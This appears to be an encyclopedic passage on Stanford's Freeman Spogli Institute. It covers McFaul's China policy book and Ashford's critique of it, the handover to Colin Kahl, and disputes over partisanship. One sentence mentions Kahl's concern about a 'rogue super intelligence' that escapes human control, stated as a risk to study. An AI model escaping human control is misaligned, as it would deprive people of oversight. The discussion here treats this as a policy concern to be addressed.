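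In an earlier article for The Washington Quarterly, McFaul (2021) warned that treating the rivalry with China as a repeat of the Cold War could lead to a wrong diagnosis and therefore to wrong policies. He thought ignoring the parallels would also be a mistake, because the United States could learn from what it had done well and badly. In the book, the main similarity he sees is a worldwide contest between democracies and autocracies. He wants the United States to respond with some of what helped it in the Cold War, including strong alliances, military power and heavy spending on research.

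The largest difference is economic, since the Soviet Union traded little with the West and China trades with almost everyone. Another difference, in McFaul's view, is that the greatest threats to the United States today are internal. He argues that President Trump has weakened or destroyed most of the advantages the country had in the Cold War.

McFaul sees China as the stronger rival and has called Russia its "sidekick". But Russia is already fighting a war of conquest in Europe, while the main military danger from China is a possible war over Taiwan. He also thinks Americans underestimate Putin's efforts to spread illiberal, nationalist ideas abroad.

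The two systems of government also differ, and McFaul regards Putin's rule as far more personal. In China the Communist Party still matters, and its regional and central leaders compete for influence. Xi Jinping holds much more power than he did a decade ago, but specialists can still spend hours discussing who ranks where in the party leadership. In Russia, McFaul said, nobody matters except Putin. He nevertheless expects the two governments to stay close because both fear democratic movements and ideas.

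McFaul bases his technology policy on the economic difference. He supports decoupling, the deliberate cutting of economic or technological ties with another country, only in selected fields. Manuel and colleagues (2019) had taken a similar middle position in an FSI-hosted report on the technology race, which recommended that the United States contest, compete and collaborate with China. On November 18, 2026, McFaul restated his position in an excerpt from the book, posted as *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, and called it a "Goldilocks solution" between complete containment and complete cooperation.

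| Field | McFaul's preference |
|---|---|
| The most advanced AI chips | Restrict exports to China |
| Research, investment and technology that help the Chinese military | Stop them |
| Chinese military and intelligence officers at US universities | Keep them out |
| Data from internet-connected cars sold in the United States | Block transfer to China |
| Other AI research | Keep some contact between American and Chinese researchers |
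| Textiles, plastics and similar goods | Keep buying them abroad |

McFaul argues against cutting all ties with China. He cites an estimate that the American economy would lose more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. In his view, separating the semiconductor industry alone would hurt Taiwan and other friends of the United States, and developing countries would not join an American bloc if China offered them cheaper cars, AI models and roads. He adds that a failed attempt would make the United States look weak. After more than four years of work on sanctions, he points out that the democracies could not isolate even the much smaller Russian economy.

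His other main argument is that Xi has more to lose from invading Taiwan if Chinese factories need foreign parts and customers. China also imports fuel by sea, which other navies could intercept. But trade deters Xi only if he expects to lose it. If the world could not isolate Russia, he may reasonably doubt that it would isolate China. McFaul partly concedes this, since he worries that the United States could not persuade other countries to impose effective sanctions after an invasion.

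McFaul also accepts that chip controls have led the Chinese government to invest more in its own chip industry and to restrict some trade with the United States in return. Open AI models, which anyone can download, pose a harder problem. McFaul wants American companies to develop them to compete with Chinese models around the world, but without helping the Chinese military or the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Once a company releases a model openly, it has little control over who uses it.

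In October 2025 McFaul told student journalist Erin Kim (2025), in *Michael McFaul on his book “Autocrats Vs. Democrats”*, that the United States had brought China into the world economy too fast and with too few conditions. He said it had underestimated the damage to its own industry and let itself become dependent on China for rare earths and other minerals. He wanted the United States to buy from more countries and "run faster at home", with more research funding and a welcome for foreign students. A year later he was preparing a paperback edition of the book and asked readers for comments on the technology strategy.

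### The dispute over the book

The foreign policy scholar Emma Ashford reviewed the book harshly in *A Nostalgic Read for Foreign Policy Elites* (Reason, 2025). She thought it felt as though McFaul had written it in 2015. In her view, he has complete faith in American policy since the Cold War and little interest in its unintended consequences. He gives the Iraq war only a few paragraphs and says nothing about how NATO's expansion contributed to Europe's present tensions.

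Ashford asks whether Americans would be so skeptical of military force without the Iraq war, and whether Europe's far right would be as strong without the intervention in Libya and the refugees who followed. She also asks whether Russia would have gone to war in Ukraine if the United States had not alarmed Moscow by promoting democracy in the former Soviet countries. Her last objection is that McFaul's strategy needs a powerful presidency, yet he regards the current president, Trump, as a danger to democracy.

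McFaul has addressed the point about NATO in interviews, though not in reply to Ashford. He told Kim that President George W. Bush announced a large NATO expansion in 2002, when relations with Putin were good, and that it caused little trouble. He argued that the relationship broke down after popular uprisings in Ukraine in 2004 and 2013-14, and after protests in Russia over the falsified 2011 election. Putin blamed the United States for all of them. McFaul concludes that Putin fears a democratic Ukraine more than he fears NATO.

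This is a reasonable answer on NATO, but it makes Ashford's question about democracy promotion more pressing. If Putin went to war because he feared democracy and thought Washington was spreading it, American support for democracy abroad may have added to that fear. McFaul says that the uprisings were the work of Ukrainians and Russians, and that Obama told Putin directly that the United States was not behind them. That may well be true, but American programs could still have affected what Putin believed.

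McFaul does admit some mistakes. He told Kim that the United States should have helped Russia in the 1990s as it had helped Germany and Japan after 1945, and that he himself had been complacent. But on Russia he mostly regrets that the United States did too little, whereas Ashford thinks it did too much in too many places. Other critics share her view. The American Conservative's *Propaganda Reset* described the book as "liberal imperialism", and The Ideas Letter's *Cold War Fixations* called its worldview stale.

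McFaul and Ashford disagree partly about what causes events. McFaul has long believed that individual leaders matter more than many political scientists think, and he said in the Wire China interview that five years in government had strengthened that belief. He therefore looks first to Putin's choices to explain the war, while Ashford looks to the policies Putin was reacting to.

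## What McFaul left and what Colin Kahl has begun, 2025 to 2026

McFaul stepped down at the end of December 2025, after 11 years as director. In his farewell letter in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), he wrote that during his tenure FSI had added three centers and enlarged its master's program. It had appointed 18 senior fellows, two center fellows and four senior research scholars, and raised endowments for seven senior fellowships. He wrote that its staff was approaching 500, and he listed partnerships with institutions including the Hoover Institution and the Kyiv School of Economics.

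Eighteen senior fellows in 11 years is a steady but not extraordinary pace. FSI grew from 21 professors to 32 in Blacker's nine years, and Cuéllar counted six faculty hires in about 18 months. The three directors may have counted different kinds of posts, and McFaul did not say how many senior fellows left while he was director. The seven endowed fellowships may matter more in the long run because their funding is permanent.

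McFaul also reported that FSI's revenue rose from $31.1 million in the 2015 academic year to $60.6 million in 2025, an increase of about 95 percent. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so revenue grew by about 45 percent in real terms, or a little under 4 percent a year. FSI had taken in about $28 million in 2008-09, so if the figures are comparable, its revenue had barely kept up with prices between then and McFaul's arrival.

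It is harder to say how much of the growth was McFaul's doing. His letter does not divide the total into gifts, grants and endowment income. Stock prices rose strongly during his directorship, which tends to increase what a university's endowment can pay out. Some of the new money probably came with the new centers, for specific purposes.

### Health, food and regional studies

The three centers McFaul added deal with technology, China or defense, but much of FSI's research in his last year had little to do with these subjects. The institute's *2025 FSI Faculty Output* lists 193 publications, 78 courses, 310 invited talks and 247 policy activities. The totals are approximate because a few of the activities took place in 2024.

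Some of the most practical work was in public health. Stephen Luby and his colleagues studied brick kilns in Bangladesh, whose smoke causes an estimated 6,000 or more premature adult deaths a year. In a randomized trial of 357 kilns, they offered some owners training and technical support for cheap improvements in insulation and management. About 65 percent of the kilns offered this help adopted the two most important changes. Those that did used 24 percent less coal for the same number of bricks and produced 21 percent less carbon dioxide and fine particle pollution. Bangladesh's environment ministry had refused to deal with informal brickmakers but changed its position after seeing the results. More than 500 kilns have since converted.

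Luby's group had also found that traders were coloring turmeric with lead chromate, which is poisonous. Before the authorities acted, 47 percent of samples from Dhaka's main wholesale market contained lead, and at the latest check none did.

Karen Eggleston, a health economist, published research on robots in nursing homes, dementia care and the value of health spending in South Korea. David Lobell examined how half a century of climate change had affected the main farming regions, and Marshall Burke estimated deaths from wildfire smoke in the United States. Jennifer Burney and her colleagues found that irrigation projects led by women in northern Benin improved some measures of children's nutrition.

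The regional scholars' work was just as varied. Paul Chang lectured in Seoul on the South Korean family, and Hongbin Li, one of SCCEI's leaders, published a book on China's college entrance exam. Lisa Blaydes studied what people in the Arab Gulf states think of China's growth, a regional subject that also bears on great power competition.

The list shows that health and food remained active fields at FSI under McFaul, whose own interests lay elsewhere, as one would expect in an institute whose centers choose their own research. But one year's list cannot show whether these fields became more or less prominent during his tenure.

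In McFaul's last year, CDDRL also started a Democracy Action Lab, which works with practitioners to stop democracies from weakening, and FSI endowed the center's Israel studies program.

### Kahl's road to the directorship

Colin Kahl grew up in Richmond, California, and Stanford rejected him twice, first for undergraduate and then for graduate study. He wrote his doctorate at Columbia on the causes of civil wars and state failure. He was teaching at the University of Minnesota when the September 11 attacks made him want to work in government as well as study it.

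In 2005 Kahl went to the Pentagon on a fellowship and joined a small office that was helping the military adapt to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Under President Obama he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for the Middle East from 2009 to 2011, and later Vice President Biden's national security adviser. His highest post, from 2021 to 2023, was under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's third-ranking civilian position. He oversaw the drafting of the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which focused on China, and helped secure more than $40 billion in military aid for Ukraine.

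Back at Stanford, Kahl became faculty director of CISAC's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which had begun in the Cyber Policy Center. The program studies cybersecurity, AI, and how the United States and its allies can keep their lead in AI. In 2025 Kahl published two articles on the AI race in Foreign Affairs and co-wrote a report on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. He also lists among his policy work unofficial US-China talks on military AI and a private meeting on the security implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

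The Freeman Spogli Institute announced in November 2025 that Kahl would be its next director. McFaul later said that members of the selection committee had told him the size of Kahl's agenda impressed them most.

### Four questions

Kahl explained that agenda in late January 2026 on the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast, World Class, which he was taking over from McFaul. He named four questions on which he wanted the institute to have an impact.

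| Question | Kahl's examples | Related work at FSI under McFaul |
|---|---|---|
| The new geopolitics | A stronger China, strained American alliances, countries that refuse to take sides | *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, SCCEI, the Gordian Knot Center |
| Technology companies as international actors | Company control of cloud services, social media, undersea cables and satellites | The Cyber Policy Center's research on platforms |
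| Existential risks | Nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, "rogue super intelligence" | CISAC's research on nuclear weapons and biosecurity |
| The future of democracy | Pressure from Russia and China, erosion within democracies | CDDRL, *Securing American Elections* |

McFaul would have recognized most of this as his own agenda, and he said on the podcast that it was the right one for the moment. But the two sometimes explain events differently. McFaul gives great weight to individual leaders, while Kahl thinks the changes in world politics are largely structural. Kahl described President Trump's policies as partly a result of those changes, though the policies also speed them up.

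Kahl also seems to see China's aims differently from McFaul, whose book centers on the contest between democracy and autocracy. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *How U.S. Competition with China is Shaping the Global Political Landscape* (2026) reports Kahl as saying that China focuses on trade and isn't dedicated to turning democracies into autocracies, though it might welcome that.

Kahl attributes more power to technology companies than FSI did in McFaul's first years. *Securing American Elections* treated Facebook and Google mainly as places where foreign governments could interfere, and discussed what rules they should follow. Kahl regards the largest companies as powers in their own right, with "near sovereign control" over parts of daily life. He pointed out that the chip company Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, which would put it in the top half of the G20 if it were a country's GDP. His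 argument about control of infrastructure doesn't depend on this comparison, which exaggerates because GDP measures a year's output, while a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years.

Kahl used "rogue super intelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than people that escapes their control. CISAC, one of FSI's centers, already had an initiative on the wider subject of existential risk, and Luby taught an undergraduate course called Preventing Human Extinction. In his farewell letter, McFaul wrote about AI as a race with China and as a problem of regulation. Kahl has placed the possible loss of control over AI in the same category as nuclear war, which gives it a higher standing at FSI than a single center's initiative could.

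### Kahl's first year

Kahl said he wanted FSI "to add up to more than the sum of its parts". His first step, in February 2026, was to start a quarterly series on the state of the world, in which scholars from different centers discuss current affairs before a Stanford audience. At the first event, Larry Diamond warned that a Chinese lead in AI and quantum technology would be a disaster for freedom. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *New Quarterly Event Series at FSI Makes Sense of a Turbulent World* (2026) quotes Kahl as saying the race would determine "whose technological backbone" most people would use to get their information.

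The second event, in May, was about AI, biotechnology and geopolitics. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI Scholars Examine AI, Biotech Advances, and Geopolitical Competition* (2026), the speakers included the bioengineer Drew Endy, Jeff Hancock, and Andrew Grotto, who now directs the geopolitics program at CISAC.

Endy also spoke on a panel that Kahl led at Stanford's reunion weekend that fall. Morgan (2026) reports in *A Guide to Solving Global Challenges with Stanford Scholars* that Endy told the audience he had just designed a synthetic genome for a bacterium on a flight from Washington, using the AI model Claude on his laptop. The same tools could help someone make a biological weapon. Kahl responded that such dangers were choices rather than "inevitabilities", and that people could keep the problems solvable.

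In October Kahl interviewed Amy Zegart, an intelligence specialist and senior fellow at both FSI and Hoover. According to the summary in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026), they discussed why the most advanced AI models need independent testing. They also discussed what a hack that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, implied about concentrated corporate power. Zegart thinks that private companies increasingly hold the expertise in new technology, which leaves the government with blind spots.

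James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, replaced Scott Sagan as co-director of CISAC on September 16, 2026. The center has had co-directors from two different disciplines since its founding. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026) says that his current research includes AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence. Fearon was already a senior fellow at FSI, and as a Pentagon adviser he had worked on the 2022 defense strategy that Kahl oversaw.

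The other director will be Mykel Kochenderfer, an engineer who starts on January 1, 2027. His research contributed to a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid a collision, and he now works on the safety of AI. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), he said he worried about people relying on AI before anyone had adequately tested it. He wants to find out whether practices from aviation and nuclear technology, where countries share standards and safety information, could be applied to AI, though he accepts that some things will have to be done differently. Sharing may be difficult, since governments and companies that see AI as a race have reasons to keep such information to themselves.

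Kahl welcomed both men, but it is not clear how much he was involved in choosing them. Kochenderfer's appointment fits Kahl's agenda especially well. It also gives AI safety work at CISAC a leader with a faculty post in the engineering school.

Several other new activities are the work of the centers rather than Kahl. CISAC's Indo-Pacific Policy Lab and its fellowship on Indian and American security began under Sagan and his late co-director, Rodney Ewing. In June 2026 Kahl's former program held a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment on what other countries want from AI. According to CISAC (2026), the organizers believe the United States has only a short and probably shrinking period in which its lead lets it shape how AI spreads.

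FSI has so far cooperated with Hoover mostly through conversations. One of Kahl's first podcasts paired H.R. McMaster, a Hoover scholar who was national security adviser in Trump's first term, with Jake Sullivan, who held the same post under Biden.

### The dispute over partisanship

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, immediately opposed Kahl's appointment. Its article *Colin Kahl, “Russiagate” Promoter, Appointed as Director of Freeman Spogli Institute* argued that his record disqualified him from leading a nonpartisan institute and that FSI should find someone else.

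Much of the case against Kahl came from his old tweets. He had called the Republicans the "party of ethnic cleansing" after Trump withdrew troops from Syria, and written "we are going to die" when Trump replaced McMaster. In 2017 he said the Steele dossier, a collection of largely unproven claims about Trump and Russia, had held up "pretty well". The Review also complained that he had wrongly predicted wars over several of Trump's decisions, including the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. When Biden nominated Kahl to a Pentagon post, Vice President Harris had to break a tie in the Senate.

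In *Beginning a New Chapter at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies*, Kahl promised to lead FSI in a nonpartisan manner, as he said he had done as a senior Pentagon official, when he never asked or cared which party his staff supported. On the podcast he added that he had worked for two Republican and two Democratic secretaries of defense. That description is somewhat generous, because all of his political appointments came from Democrats. He worked at the Pentagon under President Bush on an outside fellowship, and Robert Gates, a Republican, was in Obama's cabinet when Kahl worked for him.

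Kahl's appointment was not much of a departure for FSI in these respects, since McFaul was also a political appointee and often criticized Trump while he was director. The articles McFaul listed in his review of 2025 include "Trump Is Once Again Acting as Putin's Agent". He applauded Trump's commitment to ending the war in Ukraine but objected to the pressure on Ukraine to make concessions and to the dismantling of the US foreign aid agency.

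But that comparison also supports the critics' case. Of the five directors since 2003, all but Casper had worked in a Democratic administration. This pattern seems a better reason for concern than Kahl's tweets, because it could discourage conservative scholars and students from seeing FSI as a place for them. It doesn't show that any of the four favored Democrats in hiring or funding, and the Review offered no evidence that Kahl had done so at CISAC.

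Kahl's promise was about how he would run FSI, and he has continued to give his opinions. At the February event he described Trump's actions in Venezuela as "a strange combination of drug enforcement and imperial oil extraction". A director can say this in public and still treat colleagues fairly, but such comments make it harder to persuade people who already doubt FSI's neutrality.

### The Program on Great Power Competition

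McFaul said in *Reflecting on Progress* that he would keep his other posts at Stanford. He planned to start a Program on Great Power Competition at CISAC in January 2026 with Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist at Hoover, and James Goldgeier, who would cover Europe. The program is the clearest example so far of joint research between FSI and Hoover in Kahl's first year.

The idea came from a gap McFaul noticed while writing *Autocrats vs. Democrats*. He found a large literature on the capabilities of the United States, China and Russia, and another on their intentions, where scholars agree much more about Putin's than about Xi's. But he found few books on how the competition affects other countries. He mentioned a very good one about China's influence in Zambia, in which Russia, Europe and the United States hardly appear.

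McFaul and his colleagues want to compare how the great powers use trade, aid, weapons and other tools of influence in the same countries, and to learn which tools work. They intend to have experts on each country do most of the writing, and McFaul expects the project to take many years. He also plans to study how technology affects competition between the powers, especially the United States and China.
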